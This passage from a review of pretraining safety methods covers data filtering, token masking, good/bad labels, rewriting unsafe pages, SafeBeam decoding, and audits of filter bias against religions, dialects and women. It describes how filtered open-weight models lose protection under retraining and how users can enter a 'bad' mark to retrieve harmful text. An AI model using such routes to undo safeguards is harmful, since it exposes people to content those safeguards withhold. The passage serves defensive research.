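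At the time, the team played down this weakness, arguing that a person who can find the right document for the model can also read it without the model's help. O'Brien has since written that he worries the paper made filtering look too good. He now thinks he was judging by the chatbots of 2025. In his view, agents that work for hours on a person's behalf can do much more with a document than that person could, so filtering alone isn't enough for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

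A developer's statement that it filters harmful content may also mean less than a reader assumes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its pretraining data as filtered for harmful content, but the categories it lists are personal data and not-safe-for-work material. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work, and its description of the filter includes no measurements of the filter's effect.

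### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine, which showed that a filtered model can still learn to refuse medical questions, also addressed the capability lost through filtering. A page about farming may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or remove the entire page. Keeping it is risky because models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

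The experiment used two methods to filter individual tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. Removal takes out more knowledge but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

To identify medical tokens, Rathi and Radford first labeled a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature. They then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier used the context before and after each word, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89.

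One study compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. The aim was to raise loss on medical papers without raising it on biology papers. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering raised loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

The advantage grew with model size. Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a certain loss on medical text, and that an unfiltered model needs only C₀ to reach the same loss. The slowdown is then

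slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown and token removal more than a 7,000-fold slowdown. The second figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the experiment. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the largest model used nearly 900 times the compute of the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The gap between the two methods is large whatever the exact figure.

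Results on other tests were consistent with the loss figures. After token filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly below unfiltered models on biology, and no worse than them on other subjects. They misused medical words when answering open questions about health, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Unlearning methods try to erase a subject from a finished model. Retraining one of the token-filtered models on medicine until it matched the unfiltered one took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading unlearning method, compared with only 1.5 times for document filtering.

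Loss masking is attractive for religious text. In a commentary on the Sword Verse, for example, a model could take the first half of the verse as context and train only on the scholar's explanation of the verse's limits. Nobody appears to have tried this.

Labeling errors would be a problem for filtering extremist text. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their medical labels and found that even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious and training a larger model, but the model then loses some ability in every area. Labels for extremism would be less accurate to begin with. In a test by Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4o's error rates on hate and violence correspond to an F1 score of only about 0.66, though the test was deliberately hard.

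It is also unclear which words to hide in the 1998 tract, because its harm comes from how it combines ordinary scripture, history and law.

### From facts to justifications

The studies of weapons and medicine removed facts, so they give developers only limited evidence about removing extremist text. A model can't derive most facts from general principles. For example, researchers learn how a particular virus behaves through laboratory experiments, and a model trained without any reports of the results has to guess.

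A justification of harm requires much less specialized material. A model can learn the grievances in the 1998 tract from newspapers and its doctrine of defensive jihad from legal scholarship. The tract interprets those grievances as a war on God, and many religious writers have interpreted many wars in similar ways. Only the ruling that Muslims must kill civilians is distinctively extremist, and history books describe and condemn similar conclusions by other groups.

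The same is true of secular arguments. Someone can build most of a case for revenge from the ideas that people may use force in self-defence and that one group has wronged another. To remove all such ideas from the training data, a developer would have to delete much of law, history, ethics and scripture, and the resulting model would be useless for most serious conversation about war.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of part of this argument. Let D be a sample of harmful documents and Θ the numbers that make up the trained model. The mutual information I(D; Θ) measures how much one reveals about the other. If a filter removes every document in D, and the safe documents were drawn independently, then

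I(D; Θ) = 0

The model now carries no information about those documents, but it may still be able to do the harmful task, because the safe documents may support the task by themselves. For example, a model could construct bin Laden's argument without holding any trace of his wording. The assumption of independence also makes the filter look more effective than it would be in practice. In a real corpus, news reports and scholarship quote extremists, so some information about the tracts would survive.

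O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They speculate that filtering can remove knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small set of documents, but may not prevent propensities, which don't require precise knowledge. Their tests provide some evidence for this. Models that Maini, Goyal and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content were no more consistently resistant to harmful retraining than unfiltered models.

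Their hope that training data would be hard to obtain doesn't apply to justifications either. Collecting specialist biology data takes experts, but the 4chan dataset and the 1998 tract are already public. A user could also paste the tract into the prompt, and a model that can follow a biology abstract can presumably follow the tract too.

The difference between facts and justifications is one of degree. A sufficiently capable model might reconstruct some missing science from general chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford warn that larger models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Some justifications also depend on obscure rulings or the private language of a forum. But arguing that an enemy deserves to suffer takes little reasoning ability, and the most widely used models can already argue almost any position.

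### Whether filtering weakens the habit

Even if all this is true, filtering may still help. A model that could assemble an argument for killing might do so less often, or less well, if it had never read one. Filtering might therefore change the model's disposition even if it leaves most of the knowledge in place.

The toxicity experiments offer some support. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models had certainly learned enough English to produce insults, but they did so less often, even after harmless openings. This fits the mixture formula, in which removing a source lowers its weight in every context. But the experiment measured wording, and Perspective API both selected the documents to remove and scored the results. The models may have learned to avoid only what that classifier detects, and the 1998 tract could have passed both the filter and the test.

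These models also had no post-training when the researchers measured their toxic writing, and in the 4chan experiment preference training reversed the difference. That experiment used small models, but it is a reason not to assume that a less toxic base model makes a less toxic assistant.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model made fewer misaligned choices after the researchers removed most discussion of AI from its pretraining data, which is closer to a change in disposition. Filtering brought only marginal gains when the model also learned from stories about well-behaved AI systems, and none when the researchers added those stories in a further round of pretraining at the end. They concluded that the benefit didn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data.

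This strengthens the case for adding good examples, though only indirectly for arguments for violence. Adding text also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false documents about biological threats into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to obscure what the model knew. The filtered models often did better on the knowledge test as a result, perhaps because they learned enough about the subject from the documents to guess well. Adding text therefore seems more promising for changing a model's behavior than for removing its knowledge.

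Chen and colleagues suggest that removing documents which encourage deception or sabotage by AI systems might make models less inclined to such behaviour, but they didn't test this.

Fluency is harder to judge. Rathi and Radford's medical models show that a filter can ruin a model's command of a subject, but their filter removed a whole field, including its vocabulary. Without extremist tracts, a model would probably be worse at the details that mark a writer as an insider, such as which verses and jurists a movement cites and what its coded terms mean. It would still learn to write persuasively from sermons, speeches and legal opinions. It might be less convincing to a committed member of the movement but just as convincing to a newcomer, who wouldn't notice the missing details. It would also be worse at recognising real extremist writing, as Llama 3.3 was with the phrase "going ER".

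General benchmarks would not show that a model has lost knowledge of how extremists argue, because it can answer questions on physics and school history without that knowledge. Annotators who reviewed filtered sentences for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) feared the loss of health information and political viewpoints, which general benchmarks would not show either.

An experiment could test separately whether extremist tracts make a model more likely to defend harm unprompted and whether they make it better at justifying harm. Researchers would train one model on a corpus with the tracts and another on a corpus where ordinary political and religious writing of the same length replaced them, then give both the same post-training. They would count how often each model defended harm without being asked. They would also ask each model for a justification and have readers who didn't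 know which model wrote it rate how persuasive it was. If the argument from facts to justifications is right, the persuasiveness ratings should differ little, even if one model defends harm unprompted more often.

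## Experiments that keep harmful text but label or rewrite it

Developers can also keep harmful text in the corpus but change how the model learns from it. They can label the text, so that the model learns to write that way only when the label is present, or rewrite it with context that explains what is wrong with it. The goal of both methods is a model that knows about harmful arguments but isn't inclined to produce them.

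### Good and bad marks

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a special token before each one to mark it as good or bad. They then trained the models in the usual way and generated text by starting with the "good" token.

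The model's writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without marks. The researchers used the same classifier to assign the marks and score the results, which may exaggerate the drop. Marking sentences worked much better than marking whole documents. Adding marks only after ordinary pretraining was also far less effective, even with 1.6 billion tokens of marked text.

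By the mixture formula, a mark can reduce the weight of harmful text as much as deletion does. In the earlier example, a context gave extremist text odds of 400 to 1,999, or a weight of 17%. Suppose that a classifier marks 90% of extremist text as bad, and wrongly marks 5% of everything else. After a good mark, the odds are

400 × 0.1 : 1,999 × 0.95 = 40 : 1,899

This gives a weight of about 2%, the same as after deleting nine tenths of the extremist documents. After a bad mark, the odds are 360 to 100, so the weight is 78%. The model has kept its knowledge of extremist text, and anyone who can enter the bad mark can retrieve it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block the mark, but a developer who publishes the model's parameters can't stop users from entering it.

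Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, 2023) used ordinary words as labels. They scored passages with Perspective API and began most of the toxic ones with either a score ("toxicity: 0.5") or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." They gave many of the least toxic passages the opposite label and left all other passages unchanged. When generating text with the models, they put the non-toxic label before each prompt.

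Sentence labels reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic by 61%, while replacing the toxic passages with clean ones reduced it by only 17%. The labelled models also became slightly better at detecting offensive text, whereas the toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested had weakened this ability.

Most of the reduction depended on using the label during generation. Without the label, the reduction was only about 7%, which is 54 percentage points smaller. Training on labelled text therefore did little to change the models' default output.

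Both studies measured toxic wording. The 1998 tract might well have received the good mark.

### The parts of Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues combined labeling with rewriting to train models of 1.7 billion parameters. A GPT-4 model first graded 10,000 examples from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers trained a classifier on those grades. The classifier and a second language model then scored a corpus of 600 billion tokens, and the researchers kept the higher score for each page. In a test, this method caught 95% of the pages that the GPT-4 model had scored 1 or higher, but it also flagged many safe pages.

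The researchers treated the unsafe pages in several ways:

- Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters, rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcasts, conversations between parent and child and so on. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The result was more than 100 billion tokens.
- A model turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why.
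- Llama 3.1 then turned those dialogues into "moral education", meaning articles about the ethical principle behind each refusal.
- In one version of the training data, unsafe passages also carried a special warning token, which the researchers inserted at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

The warning token works differently from Korbak's marks when the model generates text. At each step, a search program called SafeBeam measures how likely the model is to produce the warning token after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the token and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

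All the models had the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals. Maini and colleagues then trained them briefly on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests after the mathematics training and, where reported, their average accuracy on nine general tests.

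| Pretraining data | Attack success | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus warning tokens and SafeBeam | 8.4% | not given |

### Whether exclusion by itself made the models less safe

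Training only on safe pages raised attack success by five points. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The steering results with 4chan text are consistent with this explanation, but five points is a small difference for what seems to be a comparison of one training run of each kind.

Keeping only the safe pages, those scored 0, also removed much harmless writing. The scoring instructions give 1 point for mild profanity and 2 for brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs, so the model's training data lacked much ordinary discussion of politics and religion. Its result is evidence against a very broad filter, but a filter that removed only extremist tracts might not have the same effect.

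Immediately after post-training, all the models gave almost no harmful answers. The differences in the table appeared only after the mathematics training. These differences matter most for open models, which users often train further, and less for an assistant whose developer controls every stage of training.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested adding the rewritten pages and refusals to safe pages from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Among the base models, the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The study didn't include a model trained on raw web text, so the results don't show whether excluding harmful pages was also worse than leaving them in unchanged.

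Sam and colleagues also found that the best starting time depended on how the model generated text. Starting after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models under ordinary sampling, while SafeBeam generally worked best when the warning tokens were present from the start. They don't know why the two differ. Starting later also meant less rewritten text, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of rewritten text.

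### What the other parts contributed

Adding the rewritten pages lowered attack success by about ten points compared with the safe-only model, and by about five compared with the model trained on raw text. This result is the most relevant to scripture and commentary because the added text explained harmful ideas rather than only showing an assistant refusing.

The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by another 8.5 points, but they closely resemble the test. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will probably refuse more of them, whatever it has learned about why they are wrong. Moral education lowered the rate by a further five points. The researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so moral education might have had a larger or smaller effect if the dialogues had not been added first.

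The final drop in attack success, from 20.0% to 8.4%, came from combining the warning tokens with SafeBeam. When the researchers used the tokens only in post-training, attack success was about 30%, so learning them during pretraining seems to matter. SafeBeam also changes how the model selects words, so 20.0% is a fairer measure of the effect of the training data alone.

Attack success combines several of the five outcomes in one score. Maini and colleagues print examples of harmful answers from a different model. Some justify harm, such as a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty and a poem glorifying the Holocaust, while others spread a false story about a president or mock overweight people. Without separate scores, we can't tell from the drop to 8.4% how much less often the models justified harm.

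The protection may also be limited. In the tests for *Deep Ignorance*, these models didn't consistently resist retraining on harmful material, which is a harder test than retraining on mathematics. Later training can also undo what a model learned from documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model in which the effects of documents about misbehaving AI tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning.

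General ability seems to fall only slightly, but the tests were not very sensitive. All the models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, barely above guessing. Accuracy on trivia questions was 35.2% for the model trained on raw text and 33.3% for the one trained on safe pages, rewritten text, refusals and moral education, possibly because the rewriting lost some facts. Sam and colleagues found the opposite. Their model trained with rewritten text from the start scored 12.7% on trivia, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe pages.

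The evidence on unnecessary refusals is mixed too. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no loss of helpfulness, although they mention a modest loss in their introduction. In the follow-up, models given the added text early were slightly more likely to comply with ordinary requests. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but more of the answers they gave were helpful.

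### Confining bad behaviour to a token

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used a special token to contain the effects of bad examples in post-training. They first trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents about a "quarantine" context, marked by a new token, in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes. They then trained it to give risky advice with the token in its system prompt, and tested it without the token. On tests that did not resemble the risky advice, it gave misaligned answers 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. The rate rose to 37% when the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, so the token did not fully contain the behavior. A model that was instead told to give harmful advice during this training did about as well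 on the same tests, and better on new requests for advice. The token method was not consistently effective in a smaller model and had mixed results in a larger one.

### One polemic in three versions

None of these five studies set out to test labelling or rewriting on religious text. The example below is therefore an inference from how the methods work. Imagine a blog post that quotes half of the Sword Verse:

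> The Quran orders Muslims to kill the polytheists wherever they find them. That is what your Muslim neighbours believe.

A model trained on the raw post could learn to follow the half-verse with an accusation against living Muslims. The post omits the exemptions around the verse, so the model would not learn them from it. But it would also learn how such polemics are written, which is useful for moderation.

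The effect of a label depends on where it goes. In a post that quotes part of a verse and then makes a prejudiced accusation, a classifier that scores single sentences may mark the quotation as bad because it contains "kill", and the accusation as good because it contains no insult. These labels would be the wrong way round, since the quoted command is real, though incomplete, and the prejudice is in the accusation. The warning tokens of Maini and colleagues would be scattered throughout the post, and the model would have to work out from other pages whether they referred to the verse, the accusation or Islam. It could learn that the accusation was the problem if commentaries that quote the verse had no warning tokens, but if they had them too, it would more likely learn to treat the verse itself as unsafe.

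A rewritten version might read:

> The Quranic verse about killing polytheists concerned groups that had broken their peace treaties and made war on the early Muslims. It tells believers to let those who repent go, and the next verse requires safe conduct for any who ask for protection. Some critics quote only part of the verse to argue that Islam commands violence, but a single verse doesn't show what individual Muslims believe.

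A model could learn from the new version that the exemptions follow the command, and how the critic's argument works. Its training data would contain less of the wording of real polemics, so it might be worse at recognising them. The new version still mentions Islam and killing together. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that models have difficulty learning negated and conditional statements from documents like these. A model might therefore learn the link with killing better than the explanation that limits it.

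Under the scoring instructions, this post would probably get 3 points, for a stereotype without aggressive intent, so it would go to the rewriting model. The 1998 tract would probably get 4 or 5 and become a refusal dialogue. The moral-education article would then draw on that dialogue, which may no longer contain the tract's argument about jurists and defensive jihad. As a result, the tract could get the least specific rebuttal of any of the texts, even though it makes the most developed case for killing.

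### Whose reading the context adopts

The second sentence of the rewritten post presents one interpretation as fact. It follows al-Baydawi and al-Alusi and leaves out the broader readings of al-Shafi'i and Ibn Taymiyya. The same problem arises with 1 Samuel 15. A rabbi might add that nobody can now identify an Amalekite, a Christian that Jesus told his followers to love their enemies, and a secular historian might question whether the massacre took place.

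Safety Pretraining used a fairly small language model to write the context for an imagined audience of schoolchildren. The published instructions include no request to name sources or identify whose interpretation the model gives. The model would presumably give the interpretation most common in its own training data, and few people could check more than a tiny sample of 100 billion tokens.

The rewriting can also change facts. One original page in the paper describes a postcard of the 1920 lynching of Black men in Duluth, Minnesota. The paper prints only the opening of the new version, a conversation in which a child asks about people hanging from trees. This opening leaves out the town, the year and the victims' race, and it adds the trees. Some of the missing details may appear later in the conversation, but a model that makes such changes to a short caption could easily misstate a disagreement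 between medieval jurists.

Always choosing the most peaceful reading would also be a problem, because a model trained that way might tell users that Muslim scholars had always limited the verse. A recruiter could then quote al-Shafi'i to show that the model was wrong and make its other objections to violence look unreliable. Listing every interpretation without comment would teach the model to treat the militant ones as equal to the rest. It seems better to attribute each reading to the people who held it and to say who rejected it and why. Scholars from the tradition could write some of these passages and check samples of the rest, though they would disagree with one another, and their approval wouldn't settle the wider ethical questions about using sacred texts.

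### When a warning attaches to a whole religion

A brief mention of religious beliefs can be enough to give a page a score above 0, so if developers put warning tokens on every such page, many sermons and festival notices would have them. The model could then learn to associate the warning with any mention of a religion.

Suppose that 40% of the pages about one religion have warning tokens, compared with 10% for another. If the tokens fill about 5% of the positions on the pages that have them, the model will give a warning token an average probability of about 2% on pages about the first religion and 0.5% on pages about the second. Both numbers are small, but SafeBeam has no minimum threshold, so it always discards the half of the continuations with the highest warning probabilities, even if every continuation is harmless.

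A user who asked how to celebrate spring in their town might therefore get festival ideas that include the second religion's holidays but not the first's. A test for unnecessary refusals wouldn't detect this, because the model would have answered the question. Developers could check for this before training by comparing how often ordinary pages about each religion receive the warning.

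## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters that delete text can also treat groups unequally. Researchers can measure this without training a model by running a filter on a sample of web pages and comparing what it removes across groups. Most of these audits compare genders, regions, occupations or dialects of English, so they provide less evidence on religion, and most of it is indirect.

### What developers disclose

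In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, most of which they found through public leaderboards. They looked for any description of how the developers kept harmful text out of the training data.

The developers of early models such as BERT trained them on Wikipedia and books without filtering for harm. A second group described their filters in detail and often published them. Stranisci and Hardmeier credit this to an influential 2021 critique of large language models, although C4, one of their main examples, predates it. Recent reports usually contain much less detail. Google's description for Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and little else. Meta's Llama 3 team labeled toxic text but left it in, and used the labels later in development.

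Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of a filtering strategy for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are adaptations of other developers' models, so they had no pretraining corpus of their own. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, and disclosure may have changed since. Without a developer's word list or classifier, outsiders can't check whether its filter is fair.

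### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters themselves. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl and identified mentions of people who have a Wikipedia page. They looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people. Their "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample had about 128,000 mentions of people, two thirds of which were of Western men. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed.

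| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
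| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to web text upvoted on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

According to the paper's summary, filters affect women most. This is largely true of the first five filters, which target harmful text, with some exceptions. Hatebase removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Perspective API removed mentions of post-colonial women at the same rate as those of men, and its higher rate for Western women amounts to only about four extra mentions per sample.

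The two quality filters raised women's share of mentions by much more than the C4 word list lowered it. In the table, women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the Reddit filter. A developer who used both the word list and the Reddit filter would probably increase women's share of the people mentioned.

Stranisci and Hardmeier give the quality filters less weight because these filters are poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. That is a good reason not to rely on it for safety, but it doesn't matter for representation, because a person who disappears from the corpus is missing regardless of the filter's purpose.

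The word lists also caught much ordinary text. One of the five most frequent matches for the C4 list was "dick", so the filter probably removed some of the missing Western men because they had that name. The most frequent matches for Hatebase included "slave" and "married to", which appear in scripture and in many histories and biographies. A filter using Hatebase would flag many modern translations of the Exodus story.

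Some of the gap between men and women comes from text that developers want to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A count of names can therefore make the deliberate removal of pornography look like a bias against women. An audit of religion would have a similar problem, because a count of removed mentions of Muslims would combine mentions in sermons with mentions in attacks on Muslims.

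The choice of classifier also matters, because one could remove much more of a group's writing than another. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and the FastText classifier flagged 2,649, but only 36% of the sentences FastText flagged were also flagged by profanity-check.

Stranisci and Hardmeier did not measure religion, and origin is a poor substitute for it. Their post-colonial category would group a Pakistani Muslim, an Indian Hindu and a Nigerian Christian. They plan to count mentions of communities and ethnic groups as well as named people, which would bring the method closer to a test of religious fairness.

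### A whole page for one word

The audit counted a mention as lost only if the same sentence contained a listed word. C4's makers discarded every page that contained one, so the real losses were probably larger. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured these losses by rebuilding C4 with and without the word list.

The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This is what one would expect from a rule that rejects a page for a single word. If each word has an independent chance q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability

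(1 − q)^n

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a rule that removes any document containing a listed word keeps a 400-word page 96% of the time and a 10,000-word commentary only 37% of the time. The rule therefore removes long religious writing more often than shorter texts, even if the religious writing is no more profane.

The filter would also remove some scripture because of its vocabulary. "Ass" is on the list, and in the King James Bible the last of the Ten Commandments forbids coveting a neighbour's ass. The filter would remove a page that quotes this commandment in full but keep a modern translation that uses "donkey", although the difference in wording has nothing to do with harm.

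Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, infant care and religion. The researchers also tested terms for 22 identities, including Muslims, Jews and Christians, and found that the list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. They read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

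The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough because they come from a model trained on tweets, and that model may have classified some pages partly by their swear words. The list includes a form of a racial slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without offence, which probably accounts for part of the gap. A sermon in African American English would presumably be as likely to be removed as other writing in that dialect.

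### Churches, atheists and quality filters

Only quality filters have some direct evidence on religion. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people and organisations describe themselves. They scored one other page from each site with ten filters, some designed to select good writing and some to select English.

One test kept only the pages with the top 10% of each filter's scores. A filter that scored pages by how likely their wording was under a model trained on Wikipedia kept 19% of pages from sites about God and church, which raised their share of the collection from 1.7% to 3.3%. A widely used English detector kept 21% of these pages.

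The detector also favoured some religious people. It kept 32% of pages by people who called themselves Christian, 31% of those by Catholics and missionaries, and 28% of those by atheists. It kept 17% of personal sites overall, so the religious advantage is smaller than a comparison with 10% would suggest. A filter that favoured pages like those linked from Reddit also kept 31% of atheists' pages.

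No Muslim, Jewish or Hindu roles appear in the published lists of the roles that gained or lost most. This may only mean that the filters had about an average effect on them, or that too few sites used those words, since Lucy and colleagues included only roles that appeared at least 1,000 times. "Catholic" appeared on about 1,200 sites by their count, so a slightly rarer description would have missed the cutoff.

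The English detectors could still put some faiths at a disadvantage. They scored pages from Asia lower, partly because those pages contained foreign names and passages in other languages. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as a page from a site in Northern Europe. A mosque's page that gives a verse in Arabic before its English translation, or a synagogue's page with a Hebrew blessing, might score lower for the same reason, while a church's page that quotes the Bible in English would not.

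The 10% test is much stricter than normal practice, and developers typically combine several filters. These figures therefore show which kinds of text each filter tends to keep, but not how much religious text it would remove from a real corpus.

### When a group's name counts against it

Toxicity classifiers can also make a model worse at predicting harmless text that mentions minority groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making an already trained GPT-2 model less toxic. One used a classifier to steer the model away from toxic text as it wrote. This method multiplied perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

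The researchers used 26 search terms to find the second set of tweets. Four of the terms were "Muslim", "Jew" and their plurals, and most of the others referred to sexual orientation, gender identity or ethnicity. The researchers didn't report separate results for each term, so the effect on text about religious groups could be larger or smaller than the average. They also cite a report that Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

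Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the comments that classifiers learn from. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. Annotators who don't know African American English also label harmless comments written in it as toxic.

Suppose the word "Muslim" is ten times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. A classifier gives a bland sentence a 1% chance of being toxic, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the sentence contains "Muslim", the odds become 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. A developer who removes everything above 5% will delete the sentence, while one who uses a threshold of 50% will keep it.

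Classifiers can also misjudge religious text that mentions no minority, like the dietary laws in Deuteronomy that one of them scored as highly toxic.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing pages that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. It reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening would be toxic from 44% to 17%, but the resulting model predicted C4 text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

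Filtering hurt predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse on actresses. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and filtering hurt predictions of it most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Some of this could come from having less data, which might hurt predictions for uncommon subjects and dialects regardless of what the filter removed. Welbl and colleagues didn't train a model on a random 22% of C4 to find out, and they didn't test religion.

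After strong filtering, most of the model outputs that the Perspective API classifier rated as very likely toxic seemed harmless to human raters. Under the strictest training filter, 30% of outputs with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay", so lowering the scores further might mostly have removed mentions of gay people.

### Why rare harm leads to many false alarms

Even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless documents if harmful ones are rare. Let p be the share of documents that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. For each harmful document it removes, the number of harmless ones it removes is

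f(1 − p) / (r p)

Take the earlier estimate that 1 in 2,000 documents in Dolma is extremist or hateful, and a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The result is

(0.01 × 0.9995) / (0.9 × 0.0005) = 22

In a million documents, the filter removes 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 9,995 harmless ones. To remove only one harmless document for each harmful one, the developer would need to reduce the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.045%.

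The experiment by Welbl and colleagues offers a rough parallel. Only 0.6% of C4 pages had a Perspective API score of 0.5 or more, which means they were more likely toxic than harmless, but the mildest filter, with a threshold of 0.2, removed 15%. About 24 of every 25 pages it removed were therefore more likely harmless than toxic by the classifier's estimate. Some of these may still have been toxic, since a score of 0.4 means a substantial chance of toxicity. Longpre and colleagues removed far more of C4, 39%, at a looser threshold of 0.3, perhaps because the two teams applied the classifier to long pages differently or because the classifier had changed.

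Some developers knowingly accept such losses. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list of blocked websites that includes many harmless ones, because the researchers wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible.

Wrongly removing 1% of harmless documents would hardly matter if the losses were random, but it can do more harm if they are concentrated in one faith's writing. Suppose that a faith's own writing makes up 2% of a corpus of a million documents, or 20,000 documents, and that six in ten false flags fall on it. The filter then removes about 6,000 of those documents, or 30%, but only 0.4% of the other harmless documents. A developer who checked only the overall false-flag rate, which is still 1%, would miss this difference.

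The remaining 14,000 documents would also be a poor sample of the faith's writing. The filter would probably keep festival notices and remove discussions of war, punishment and martyrdom, which include most of the arguments for limiting violence. A smaller faith with 0.5% of the corpus would have only 5,000 documents, fewer than the 6,000 false flags.

### How far better classifiers would help

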